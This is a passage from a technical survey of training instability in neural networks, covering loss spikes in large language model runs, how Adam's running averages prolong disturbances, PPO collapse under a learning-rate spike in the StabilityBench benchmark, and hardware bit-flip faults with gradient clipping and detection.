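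Good logs can supply some of the cases that a study of failures leaves out, those where no failure followed. The K2 Team compared the steps before spikes with ordinary steps, including those where the gradient grew but no spike followed. Over the last ten steps before a possible spike, each standard deviation increase in gradient size (on a log scale) was associated with nearly double the odds of a spike. Gradient size 11 to 100 steps before had no measurable association. The team suspects that the late rise is the start of the spike itself, so the correlation is well measured but has not been shown to be causal.

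### Replaying a spike

Replaying a failure is partway between studying its record and running an audit. The engineer did not choose the original disturbance, but she can go back to a checkpoint and change either the data or the model's state while keeping the other fixed.

The K2 Team's automatic restarts amounted to such a test. About 55 steps after a checkpoint at step 199,500, the loss jumped to about 18, twenty times its usual level. The software restarted training from that checkpoint. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. The team then restarted from the earlier step 196,000, and training passed the same point without a spike. It also did so in four later restarts from step 199,500.

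If the software served the same batches each time, as the word "replay" implies, those batches caused a spike only in combination with a particular state of the weights and optimizer. The retrained stretch from step 196,000 probably reached a slightly different state, because GPUs don't always round in the same way. The restarts also don't rule out a fault in the original checkpoint, or in the machines that ran it, as the cause.

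OLMo 2's training runs showed the same dependence on state. A repeated sequence could cause a spike in one data order but not after reshuffling, and in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data. Reshuffling gives the model the same sequence at a different stage of training, alongside different sequences in its batch. This comparison is less exact than feeding a complete set of suspect batches to a different checkpoint, but it supports the same conclusion.

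The optimizer offers one way for data and state to act together. OPT and K2-Horizon both used AdamW with settings that give each new gradient a weight of 0.1 in the average of gradients and its square a weight of 0.05 in the average of squares. Suppose the gradients for one weight have varied around zero with a typical size of 1, and an odd batch then produces a gradient of 10. The average gradient becomes about 1, and the average square becomes

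0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 10² = 5.95

AdamW divides the first by the square root of the second, so the weight moves by about 0.41 times the learning rate. If the typical size had been 10 all along, the average square would be 100 and the weight would move by 0.1 times the learning rate. The same gradient therefore has about four times the effect after a period of small gradients. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, also attributes spikes to "specific interactions between the data and optimizer states". When a spike occurs, Ling's software skips the update and puts the data back into a later batch at random. Reusing the data would make little sense if it were simply bad.

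An engineer can also keep the state and change the data, as PaLM's engineers did when they rolled back and skipped a batch. This got PaLM past each spike, but more followed. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested this remedy with software that skipped any batch whose loss was more than 7 standard deviations from the recent average and restored the earlier optimizer state. Further spikes followed, so skipping had only delayed the instability. One run of a 162-million-weight model also spiked while another, identical except for its seed, did not.

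K2-Horizon's spikes also returned later in training. After the successful rollback, they recurred near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. It seems likely that in these runs the state was already fragile, and the batch mainly determined when a spike occurred. A perturbation that does no harm at one checkpoint may therefore do serious harm at another a few thousand steps away, so an auditor who sees no harm from a single injection has only weak evidence of stability.

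### Errors that leave the loss looking healthy

*Training with Confidence*, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues presented in 2025, describes a serious fault in the training of BLOOM. Copies of the same weights drifted apart on different GPUs while the loss looked normal. The engineers took ten days to notice the fault and four more to find and fix its cause.

BLOOM was too large for one GPU, so its engineers split most layers across groups of GPUs. Each GPU in a group also kept a full copy of a few small layers, which held under 1 per cent of the weights. The software has to count the gradient for these copies only once when it measures the overall size of the gradient, but clip it on every GPU. Because of a bug, it clipped it only on the first GPU. Each time clipping took effect, the first GPU made a smaller update to its copy than the others did, and the copies moved further apart.

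Jiang and colleagues systematically collected 88 such silent errors from GitHub issues, Stack Overflow posts and industry reports. To test what they had learned from this failure analysis, they reproduced 20 real errors, six of them from the original collection, and built a tool called TrainCheck to detect them.

TrainCheck infers low-level rules by observing training programs that work correctly, along with the conditions under which each rule holds. It then checks those rules while another program trains. BLOOM's training broke the rule that GPUs in a group must hold identical copies of the weights that the engineers did not split. Without the condition that the weights were not split, this rule failed 38 times for every time it held in the examples TrainCheck learned from, because most weights differ between GPUs by design.

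TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 errors within one training step and identified the exact cause of ten. Methods that monitored the loss and similar statistics, together with two earlier checking tools, caught three. Audits that track only performance could miss such errors too. For example, StabilityBench's collapse time and recovery rate would not have flagged BLOOM's faulty run, because the run's loss never collapsed.

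A collection of reported errors still has selection bias. Each of the 88 became known because somebody noticed it, so the collection leaves out errors that nobody noticed and runs in which the same bug did no harm. It shows what can go wrong, but not how likely a given fault is to ruin a run.

### How StabilityBench uses failure records

StabilityBench's developers rely on failure records themselves. They claim that the models with the best final performance are often exceptionally fragile during training. For simulated robots, their main text supports this with a controlled learning-rate spike. For language models, the same part of the text cites incidents from three technical reports:

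- GPT-3: loss spikes and interruptions due to problems with the learning-rate schedule
- PaLM: an "irrecoverable divergence" from numerical anomalies in the gradient, which forced a rollback
- LLaMA: occasional sharp rises in the loss

They write that controlled perturbations "rather than post hoc failure analysis" reveal the pattern, but they offer post hoc failure analysis for these large language models.

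Their description of PaLM is also hard to reconcile with the accounts in *COPUS* and *Off-Axis, On Purpose*. Both describe roughly 20 spikes that the engineers overcame by restarting from an earlier point and skipping data, and neither mentions a numerical fault. "Irrecoverable" can at most mean that the run would not have recovered without intervention, which the engineers could not have learned from a run they restarted.

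Even if all three descriptions are accurate, they don't support a link between strong performance and fragility. Showing that link would require weaker models that were less affected by the same disturbances. The three strong models are a selection of failures, and BLOOM, which had only one spike, would be an equally good example of a strong model that trained stably.

The K2 Team's counts come closer to a fair comparison, and they show no simple relationship between model size and spikes. Including abandoned stretches of training, the model with 7 billion weights had 509 spikes in 1.1 million steps, while the one with 32 billion weights, which saw the same batches at every step, had 105. The largest model spiked most often, with 267 spikes in 210,000 steps. These models also differed in learning rate or architecture, and the largest was trained on different data, so the counts can't isolate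 the effect of size either.

StabilityBench's own experiments could have provided better evidence. Zhang and colleagues list 900 perturbed language-model runs and 300 baseline runs, on models of three sizes. Their supplement states that larger models were disproportionately fragile under optimizer perturbations, but it gives no numbers with that statement.

### Using records to choose what to inject

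Failure records are most useful to an auditor as a source of perturbations she would not have invented. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives two examples. Two early spikes came from data in which, for instance, a single token filled the model's whole context. Later, the loss repeatedly dropped for no obvious reason. The developers had sorted their data by a hash, a number computed from each text, which put duplicates at the same position in all 16 parts of the dataset. The model trained on the duplicates together and predicted them too easily, so the loss dipped 16 times in every phase of training. Masking 5 per cent of tokens at random, as StabilityBench does, would reproduce neither problem.

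An auditor could turn several of these recorded failures into controlled tests:

| Recorded failure | Perturbation | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM's clipping bug | Switch on the faulty code at a known step, then restore the correct code | Number of faulty steps |
| Mellum 2's repeated token | Replace part of one batch with sequences of a single token | Share of the batch |
| OPT's falling scaling factor | Force the factor close to zero | Number of steps before resetting it |
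| K2-Horizon's recurring spike | Add slight noise to the weights at the checkpoint before the spike | Size of the noise |

Each test needs a control from the same checkpoint and should be repeated at several checkpoints, because the results depend so much on the model's state. In the clipping test, the auditor should compare the copies of the weights directly, because the fault may never show up in the loss. The noise test would measure how far the model's state has to move before the same batches become harmless. Xia and colleagues already study hardware errors this way.

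It makes sense to start with small models, but some faults may appear only at full scale. At that scale, engineers could get controlled evidence from restarts they have to make anyway. Near step 200,520, K2-Horizon's software resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before the team rolled back further. If one restart had skipped a batch, another had lowered the learning rate and a third had continued through the spike with no changes, the team would have had a small audit of a model with 375 billion weights. It would have taken a few hundred extra steps.

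## What happens when the optimizer is disturbed?

In StabilityBench, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and TD3 agents on HalfCheetah-v3, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards. Partway through training, they briefly raised the learning rate and then restored it. The standard spike in StabilityBench is ten times the normal rate for ten steps, 30 per cent of the way through training. The three algorithms had earned comparable returns before the spike, but afterwards PPO's return collapsed and stayed down, while SAC and TD3 kept learning.

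The preprint doesn't report returns, the number of seeds or the variation between seeds for this experiment. Its compute table lists 2,400 perturbed RL runs but doesn't break them down by task, algorithm or perturbation. RL results often vary widely between seeds, so without these details a reader can't tell how often PPO collapsed. The experiment is evidence only that PPO can collapse after a spike that SAC and TD3 survive.

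The three algorithms may also have made different numbers of updates during the spike. With the settings Schulman and colleagues used for simulated robots, PPO collects 2,048 actions in each cycle and makes ten passes over them in batches of 64, for a total of 320 updates. If a "step" of the spike means one such cycle, PPO would have made 3,200 updates at the raised rate over ten steps. SAC usually makes one update per action, so it would have made only ten. StabilityBench uses the same batch size and learning rate as Schulman and colleagues, but its table of settings omits the cycle length and the number of passes.

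The preprint reports no separate results for StabilityBench's other two optimization perturbations, momentum noise and gradient rescaling. Its table of run-level metrics includes a learning-rate spike with no delay in recovery, but doesn't name the learner.

### Why a short spike should wash out

A simple model shows why PPO's failure to recover needs explaining. Take one weight with the loss ½λe², where e is the weight's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends. The gradient is λe, so a step of plain SGD with learning rate η gives

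new error = (1 − ηλ) × old error

Suppose ηλ is 0.5, so each normal step halves the error. During a tenfold spike, ηλ is 5 and the multiplier is −4, so each step overshoots the weight's best value and lands four times as far away on the other side. Ten such steps enlarge the error by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and 20 normal steps then reduce it by the same factor. The disturbed run is then 30 steps behind its control but otherwise unaffected.

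| ηλ before the spike | Effect of one spike step on the error | Effect of ten spike steps | Normal steps needed to undo them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Halves it | Shrinks it about 1,000 times | None |
| 0.3 | Doubles it | Enlarges it about 1,000 times | 20 |
| 0.5 | Multiplies it by 4 | Enlarges it about a million times | 20 |
| 1.9 | Multiplies it by 18 | Enlarges it about 3.6 trillion times | 275 |

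If ηλ is below 0.2 at the normal learning rate, the error does not grow during the spike, because ηλ stays below 2 even at the raised rate. At 0.05, the spike speeds up learning. If ηλ is between 0.2 and 2, the error grows during the spike, but the weight returns to its best value afterwards.

A lasting collapse therefore requires something this model lacks. A real network's loss has many valleys and plateaus, so a large jump can move the weights into a region where training stalls. The optimizer's state may also retain the effects of the disturbance, and in RL the damaged policy collects the data for the next updates.

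### The edge of stability

When many networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset for every step, the curvature in the steepest direction tends to rise until it hovers around 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The loss then fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling overall. Researchers call this the edge of stability. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and extends it to Adam.

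At the edge, ηλ is about 2 in the steepest direction, so a tenfold spike raises it to 20 and multiplies the error by −19 at each step. In the quadratic model, ten such steps would enlarge the error about six trillion times, and normal training could not shrink it again because the multiplier at ηλ = 2 is −1. A network can escape this growth because its curvature changes as the weights move. Some studies that Bai and colleagues review found that exceeding the limit can move the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers ηλ. The catapult phase that Levi and colleagues observed with noise nodes is a similar escape. Afterwards, the run may regain its performance but settle in a different solution from its control, or it may land in a flat region where it learns little.

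The edge of stability also complicates comparisons of early and late spikes. In StabilityBench's language-model runs, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. If it ends at zero, a tenfold spike 30 per cent of the way through training raises the rate from about 79 per cent of its peak to about eight times the peak. At 90 per cent of training, the same spike reaches only a quarter of the peak. The limit 2/η rises as η falls, so the curvature may have grown since the network trained at higher rates, and a rate that was safe early on may no longer be. An auditor would need to measure the curvature just before each spike to compare their real strength.

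### How Adam prolongs a disturbance

If m is Adam's average of the gradient g and v its average of the square, each step computes

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g
v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

and moves the weight by η × m/√v. (The full formula adds a small constant ε to √v and corrects both averages early in training.) The usual decay rates are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂, though many language-model developers use 0.95 for β₂.

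Adam's division by √v limits how far a learning-rate spike can move a weight. If gradients stay about the same size, m/√v is at most about 1, so ten updates at ten times the normal rate move a weight no further than 100 normal updates in one direction. StabilityBench uses a learning rate of 0.0003 for PPO, SAC and TD3, so the limit is about 0.03 for each weight. The preprint doesn't name the optimizer for its RL runs, but Adam is the usual choice for all three algorithms. If all three used it and made ten updates during the spike, PPO's collapse can't be due simply to a higher limit on how far its weights could move.

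The averages themselves can carry a disturbance much further in time. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient of 1 for a long while, so that m and v are both 1. It then receives a single gradient of 1,000, with no clipping to shrink it, and afterwards the gradient is 1 again. With the usual decay rates,

m = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9
v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000² ≈ 1,001

The update is 100.9/√1,001, or about 3.2 times the normal size. Fifty steps later, the outlier's effect has almost disappeared from m but not from v, so the update is only about 5 per cent of normal.

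| | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Update straight after the outlier | 3.2 times normal | 0.45 times normal |
| Update 50 steps later | 5 per cent of normal | 2 per cent of normal |
| Steps until v falls to twice its normal value | About 6,900 | About 210 |

With β₂ at 0.999, the outlier pushes the weight about as far as 32 extra normal steps would, nearly all of it within the first few dozen updates. The long period of small updates that follows reduces the weight's movement by about 5,600 normal steps' worth, which is more than a tenth of a 50,000-step run. On a performance curve, the damage would look like slow progress rather than a collapse, so an auditor who suspects it should record v as well as the loss.

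The same lag can also make Adam's updates too large. Bai and colleagues showed this on the loss ½θ² with β₂ at 0.99. As the weight θ approaches zero, its gradients shrink, and so does v. Adam divides by √v, so the effective learning rate η/√v keeps rising. With β₁ at 0.9, the stability limit for this loss is 38. Once η/√v passed that limit, at step 782, the gradients began to grow, but v kept falling for about 60 more steps because it still mostly reflected earlier small gradients. The loss spiked and came down only after the gradients had grown large enough to raise v. With β₁ at 0.6 and β₂ at 0.5, Adam averaged over far fewer steps, so v responded quickly to changes in the gradients and the loss only oscillated.

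This spike can occur without an external disturbance, bad data or a change in curvature. It also resembled spikes in real networks. A small transformer had seven loss spikes, and each coincided with a curvature measure staying above its limit for three steps in a row. In a model with 187 million weights, lowering β₂ made spikes less frequent. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their full proof covers only a single weight on a quadratic loss, and that in large models both the shape of the loss and the lag in v probably contribute to spikes.

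*COPUS* describes a case closer to a deliberate learning-rate spike. The training software raised the learning rate whenever it increased the batch size, and the loss often spiked at these points because Adam's second-moment estimate, v, still reflected the earlier gradients. Every spike faded within a few steps without intervention, even though the learning rate stayed at its new level. Adam adjusted quickly to these jumps, but they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate because the batch size changed at the same time.

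### Resetting or corrupting the averages

An auditor can disturb Adam's averages directly, and some disturbances help. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) examined Rainbow, an agent that learns to estimate future reward. Resetting only m at every iteration had little benefit, resetting only v helped considerably, and resetting both worked best. This may be because, by the calculation above, an outdated m loses nine tenths of its influence in 22 steps, while an outdated v takes about 2,300 steps with β₂ at 0.999.

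A careless reset can itself disturb training. Adam uses a step counter to correct its early updates. If the auditor sets m, v and the counter to zero, the next update has its normal size. But if she leaves the counter unchanged, the next update is about 3.2 times normal, and with a steady gradient the updates peak at about 6.6 times normal after 12 steps. Auditors who report an "optimizer reset" should therefore specify whether they also reset the counter.

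The effect of noise on m depends on the usual size of a weight's gradients. Suppose StabilityBench's momentum noise adds 0.1 to m for one weight. If that weight's gradients are normally about 1, the noise moves the weight by about one extra step in total before fading. If they are normally about 0.001, the first update is about 100 times its normal size, and the extra movement totals about 1,000 steps. Scaling the noise to each weight's √v would make its effect comparable across weights.

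### Do PPO's own data explain its collapse?

*Adam on Local Time* (2024) explains that an RL agent's training objective shifts as its policy changes. This affects PPO more than SAC or TD3. Suppose a spike damages the policy and the agent then takes 2,048 actions. These actions make up all of PPO's next batch of experience. For SAC or TD3, 30 per cent of the way through a million-step run, they are about 0.7 per cent of the stored experience, so updates still use mostly data from before the spike.

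This could explain why PPO fell further, but not why it failed to recover. Every PPO run begins with an untrained policy that collects poor data, and PPO still learns from that data. After a spike 30 per cent of the way through training, it has most of the run left to do so again. Unless Zhang and colleagues judged too early that the run had collapsed, the spike must have left PPO less able to learn than it was at the start.

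In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds for each setting. They injected no perturbation, but performance still collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots, and it did not recover.

They traced the collapse to the last hidden layer of the policy network. The inputs to its neurons grew steadily during training, while the layer's outputs became less varied. Eventually most of the neurons were inactive. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs zero and passes no gradient back when its input is negative. If its input is negative for every observation, its weights stop updating, however good the data are. The collapsed networks chose actions almost at random, regardless of the situation. Saved copies of the networks also became worse at learning new, unrelated targets.

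PPO's clipping did not prevent this. In StabilityBench's settings, clipping is meant to keep a batch from changing an action's probability by more than 20 per cent. But it only removes the gradient once the action has passed that limit, so a single large update can carry the probability far beyond it. Moalla and colleagues also found that clipping became less reliable as the network's internal representations deteriorated.

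Moalla and colleagues' experiments link the collapse to changing data. When they made more passes over each batch, which strengthens the influence of earlier experience, the networks deteriorated faster. So the data a policy collects can contribute to a lasting collapse, but the collapse lasts because the network's ability to learn is damaged. This fits PPO's collapse on HalfCheetah better than bad data alone does. It is still only a possible explanation, because the deterioration they studied built up over long runs, and nobody has shown that a short spike can cause it at once.

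Adam's running averages of past gradients are another possible cause. Moalla and colleagues note that earlier researchers attributed PPO's declining ability to learn partly to Adam. Suppose the damaged policy encounters unfamiliar situations, so that a weight's gradient becomes ten times larger and stays there. With β₂ at 0.999, the running average of squared gradients adjusts slowly, and the updates peak at about five times their normal size some 17 steps later. The disturbance would then continue after the learning rate had returned to normal. With β₂ at 0.95, the peak would be only about 1.1 times normal.

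An auditor could test these explanations by starting several copies of the training run from the end of the spike. In one copy, she would replace Adam's averages with the control's to see whether they prevent recovery. In another, she would use the control's policy to collect experience for a while, to see whether bad data prevent recovery. She would also have to record the control's action probabilities, because PPO compares the current policy with the one that collected the data. Counting inactive neurons just before and after the spike would test for damage to the network. Zhang and colleagues report none of these checks.

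### Learning rates that stay too high

In language models, high learning rates can cause a temporary or lasting rise in the loss. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a large loss spike in the first steps of fine-tuning, when a pretrained model switches to new data. The loss later fell below its starting level. Higher learning rates made the spike larger but the final loss lower. Recovery seemed to need a minimum number of steps, so an audit that stopped too soon would have made the best learning rates look the most harmful.

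The timing of spikes in long runs also points to the learning rate. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier language model from the developers of K2-Horizon, attributes loss spikes partly to aggressive learning-rate schedules and the lag in Adam's averages. The vast majority of that model's spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. *K2-Horizon* reports that 91 per cent of spikes came that early in a small model whose learning rate declined throughout, compared with 43 to 67 per cent in runs that held the rate at its peak. A falling learning rate probably suppresses later spikes, though these runs also differed in other ways.

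*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* examines a slower failure that does not reverse. It compares two models with 404 million weights, both trained on about twelve times the usual amount of data for their size. Their loss curves were nearly identical for most of training, but then the model with the higher learning rate stopped improving and its loss rose steadily.

The cause lay in the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. For each input to this layer, the gradients across all tokens add up to zero, so plain SGD leaves the average of the corresponding weights unchanged. Adam breaks this balance because it divides the gradients of common and rare tokens by different amounts. For example, gradients of −1, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to zero, but if Adam divides them by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, they become −1, 1 and 2, which add up to 2. Over many steps the average score drifts,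 and it drifts faster at a higher learning rate.

In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, since the model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. But the BF16 format rounds large numbers coarsely. Between 64 and 128, it can represent only multiples of 0.5, so scores of 100.1 and 100.2 both become 100. When smaller models computed this layer at different precisions, with five seeds for each, they failed earliest at the lowest precision and did not fail in a 32-bit format. Switching only the last layer from AdamW to SGD with momentum also prevented the failure.

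These experiments used unusually high learning rates to provoke failures in small models, so the same mechanism may be less common in ordinary training. They do show that short audits could miss failures, because a high learning rate could look harmless for a few hundred steps and still ruin the run much later.

### Pausing the optimizer

Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, tested how pausing training affects when a model first acquires a particular capability. The experiments used small language models trained with nanoGPT, a compact training program. Wang restored exact checkpoints and temporarily froze the weights or the optimizer state. In three tests with predictions fixed in advance, the capability appeared 1,800, 800 and 1,100 steps later than in the uninterrupted run.

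Wang replayed the checkpoints with different gradient-clipping thresholds as negative controls, which are changes that should not produce the effect if the proposed explanation is right. Changing the thresholds did not reproduce the delays. Wang concluded that the capability depended on how the weights and optimizer state evolved, and that gradient size alone could not explain the delays.

The preprint doesn't give the length of the pauses, which makes the delays hard to interpret. A delay of 1,800 steps is expected if training stopped for 1,800 steps, but if it stopped for only 200, the pause had an effect beyond the lost steps. The preprint also doesn't separate the delays caused by pausing the weights from those caused by pausing the optimizer state.

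The clipping controls are also weaker than they seem, because they could have failed to cause a delay even if gradient size mattered in some other respect. If clipping halves every gradient, m and √v both halve, and Adam's update is almost unchanged. If the gradients rarely reach the threshold, changing it does almost nothing. A more informative comparison would freeze the weights for a stated number of steps, once with Adam's averages frozen and once with them still updating, and subtract the length of the pause from each delay.

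Wang's other replays are more useful for choosing the size of a perturbation. Wang applied the same weight update to one checkpoint at 12.5, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the update's full size. Some responses grew roughly in proportion to the update, but others levelled off, accelerated or reversed direction. The same update also had different effects on different checkpoints. This is a single-author preprint, and general-purpose AI systems carried out much of its analysis, but Wang has published the code and records for others to check. If the pattern holds, an auditor can't infer the effect of a tenfold learning-rate spike from a twofold one and needs to test several sizes at each checkpoint.

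## What happens when hardware faults corrupt the gradients?

Silent data corruption, in which hardware miscalculates without reporting an error, often results from a manufacturing defect or wear. It is rare on any one chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate that such an error occurred every week or two during the training of its Gemini models. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, count 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, a rate equivalent to about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure.

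In a 2026 paper, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao caused such errors deliberately. They chose where and how often the errors occurred, and compared the disturbed runs with matched controls. This is one of the clearest examples of a perturbation audit, although they don't use the term.

### Flipping one bit

They trained LLaMA-type language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, each on a single GPU. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the computing time in such models, so they put the errors there. Their software flipped one bit of an input number just before a chosen multiplication instruction and restored it just afterwards, so the error affected the result but not the stored input.

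Most of their experiments used the smallest model and lasted 1,000 steps. Without faults, its loss ended at 4.30 ± 0.006 across ten seeds.

The models used the BF16 format, which stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and seven for its digits. In a first experiment, the researchers flipped one bit position at a time in all the matrix-multiplication routines, on one step in ten:

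| Bit | What it stores | Change in size when flipped | Effect on the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Digits | At most 1.5 times | None measurable |
| 7–9 | Exponent | 2, 4 or 16 times | None measurable |
| 10 | Exponent | 256 times | Higher |
| 11 | Exponent | 65,536 times | Higher |
| 12–14 | Exponent | At least 4 billion times | NaN |
| 15 | Sign | None | None measurable |

NaN ("not a number") is the code for an undefined result, and it spreads to every calculation that uses it.

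Xia and colleagues explain that flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by the factor in the table, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by that factor. For example, bit 11 is 0 in a gradient of 0.000001, so flipping it turns the gradient into about 0.066. The same bit is 1 in a gradient of 0.01, so flipping it turns the gradient into about 0.00000015. Shrinking a gradient this way removes most of one update to one weight, but enlarging it can push the weight a long way in the wrong direction. Very small gradients are therefore the most dangerous ones to corrupt.

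Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵, or 32,768, before computing the gradients and divide the gradients by the same number before clipping. Scaling temporarily raises the gradient of 0.000001 to about 0.033, so flipping bit 11 makes it smaller instead of larger. When they corrupted ten numbers per injection in a Llama model with a billion weights, the faults raised the final loss by 0.017 without scaling and by 0.0003 with it. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, the scaled gradients overflowed, so scaling was not enough by itself.

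### Why faults in the backward pass do more harm

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which goes back through the layers to compute the gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues identified five matrix-multiplication routines in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass, then disturbed them one at a time. Many faults had no measurable effect on the final loss, and nearly all the faults that measurably changed it were in the backward pass.

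The size of the gradient helps explain the difference. Before clipping, it was normally about 2, but faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. Faults in the forward pass never produced such spikes. They make the model's prediction wrong on one batch, but the resulting gradient is usually normal in size. An error in the backward pass goes directly into the gradient, and from there into the weights and Adam's running averages.

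Forward faults can still do lasting damage, as Xia and colleagues found with errors in the queries and keys. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, far more than a single flipped input. They could also detect smaller changes in the loss, because their clean runs ended within 0.0005 of each other. A lasting rise of 0.002 would stand out against that difference, but not against the variation of 0.006 between seeds that Altenbernd and colleagues used for comparison.

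In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 GPU, recorded the resulting errors, and replayed them in 7,664 training runs of GPT-2 models. Errors in the gradients of the weights had little effect, while errors in the forward outputs, or in the gradients that each layer passes back to the one before it, did more harm.

They attribute this partly to averaging. Their runs averaged gradients from 16 GPUs, each working on different data, so an error on one GPU shrank to a sixteenth of its size. But in this kind of training, errors in the forward outputs also reach the shared weights through the averaged gradient. It probably also matters that an error in a weight gradient stays in one layer, while an error in a gradient passed backwards affects every earlier layer. And averaging can't contain the largest errors. An infinite gradient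 stays infinite after division by 16, and one that is 65,536 times too large is still 4,096 times too large.

### Dose and response

To measure the effect of the dose, Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bit 13 in one routine and varied only how often they flipped it. In a separate experiment, they started the fault at step 500 and kept it on for one to nine steps. They used ten seeds for each dose.

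| Fault | Faulty steps out of 1,000 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.30 ± 0.006 |
| 1 step in 1,000 | About 1 | 4.30 ± 0.003 |
| 1 step in 100 | About 10 | 4.33 ± 0.018 |
| 1 step in 10 | About 100 | 4.77 ± 0.046 |
| Every step | 1,000 | 7.38 ± 0.073 |
| One burst from step 500 | 1 | 4.30 ± 0.005 |
| One burst from step 500 | 3 | 4.31 ± 0.006 |
| One burst from step 500 | 5 | 4.32 ± 0.007 |
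| One burst from step 500 | 7 | 4.33 ± 0.008 |
| One burst from step 500 | 9 | 4.35 ± 0.009 |

At a loss of 4.30, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 74. At 7.38, the probability is about 1 in 1,600.

The paper calls the disturbed routine "FP9", which would make it a forward-pass routine. But the paper lists only five forward routines, and it uses the same name when discussing faults in the backward pass. The researchers almost certainly mean BP9, a backward routine that they disturb at the same bit in another experiment. The difference matters to anyone repeating the test, because forward faults had so little effect.

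They suggest that training recovers between faults when faults are less frequent. Their numbers also fit a simpler pattern in which the harm is roughly proportional to the number of faulty steps. The rise in loss per faulty step is 0.003 for faults on every step, 0.005 for one step in ten, and 0.003 for one in a hundred. For bursts of three to nine steps, it is 0.003 to 0.006. If a run recovered well from isolated faults, each fault should have done much less harm when the faults were spread out. The results show no clear sign of that, although the effects of the smallest doses are hard to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

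After each burst, the loss rose gradually and then settled slightly above its earlier level. Longer bursts raised the loss more and slowed its recovery. After nine faulty steps and nearly 500 clean ones, the loss was still 0.05 above the control, or about eight times the variation between seeds. An auditor would count this as a recovery with a tolerance of 2 per cent, but not with a tolerance of 1 per cent.

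These doses also came during warm-up, a sensitive phase in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first 1,000 steps. Every run in the table ended just as warm-up did. The same number of faults might do less damage later in training.

Tyagi and colleagues found a similar range of harmful doses. In their runs, faults on 0.1 to 1 per cent of steps had no measurable effect on the final model, and damage appeared from 5 per cent upwards. But their outcomes varied far more, because they also varied the layer and the error pattern. In FP16, with faults on every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the fault-free 28.54, while the worst 5 per cent of runs finished above 192. The dose-response table above therefore describes one of the more harmful places for a fault, and a typical fault may do much less damage.

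The number format changed how runs failed. In the smaller of the two GPT-2 models, 17 per cent of the FP16 runs crashed and 11 per cent finished with a changed perplexity. In FP8, an 8-bit format, 42 per cent crashed but only 0.5 per cent finished with a changed perplexity. Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, which is true only of the runs that finished. An engineer might still prefer its failures, since a crash is much easier to notice than a slightly worse model.

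### When gradient clipping fails

Gradient clipping multiplies every gradient by τ/‖G‖ when the overall size of the gradient, ‖G‖, exceeds a limit τ. Altenbernd and colleagues set τ to 1 and found that clipping prevented the worst outcomes, but it failed in an unexpected way when the gradient size was infinite.

Clipping was off at first, and a single corrupted gradient made v, Adam's average of squared gradients, infinite. Because Adam divides by √v, the updates became zero and training stalled. A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a gradient of about 2 × 10¹⁹ overflows when Adam squares it. Adam multiplies v by 0.999 at each step, which makes an ordinary outlier fade over a few thousand steps but leaves an infinite v infinite. The affected weights would therefore stay frozen until somebody reset Adam's averages.

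With clipping on, a large but finite gradient no longer stopped training. The loss still rose repeatedly, because clipping shrinks all gradients by the same factor. If a few corrupted gradients make up nearly all of ‖G‖, they also make up nearly all of the clipped gradient, and the correct ones shrink to almost zero.

If the individual gradients are finite but their norm ‖G‖ overflows to infinity, the factor τ/‖G‖ is zero, so clipping sets every gradient to zero and the model learns nothing from that batch. If a gradient is itself infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN. In the finite case, the weights still move because Adam's average gradient keeps nine tenths of its old value. The update is about 90 per cent of the previous one, and its direction depends entirely on earlier batches.

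One such step probably does little harm in most cases, though the researchers leave open whether it could destabilize a model at a sensitive point. More work is lost in a distributed run. If one GPU's gradient makes the combined size infinite, clipping discards that step's work from all the other GPUs, which may number in the thousands.

### Detecting and repeating a bad step

A large gradient does not always cause a large change in the weights, so Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that measures the updates themselves. At each step, it computes the root-mean-square update in every group of weights and takes the largest, R. It flags the step if

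|change in R since the last step| > μ / (α√ΔG)

Here μ is the average change in R during warm-up, ΔG is the rise in gradient size since the last step, and α, which is 0.05, sets the sensitivity. If the gradient size rises by 1, the detector flags a change in R of more than 20 times the average. If it rises by 100, the detector flags a change of more than twice the average. The detector also flags any step whose gradient size is infinite or NaN. The software repeats a flagged step from the same state and uses the new result.

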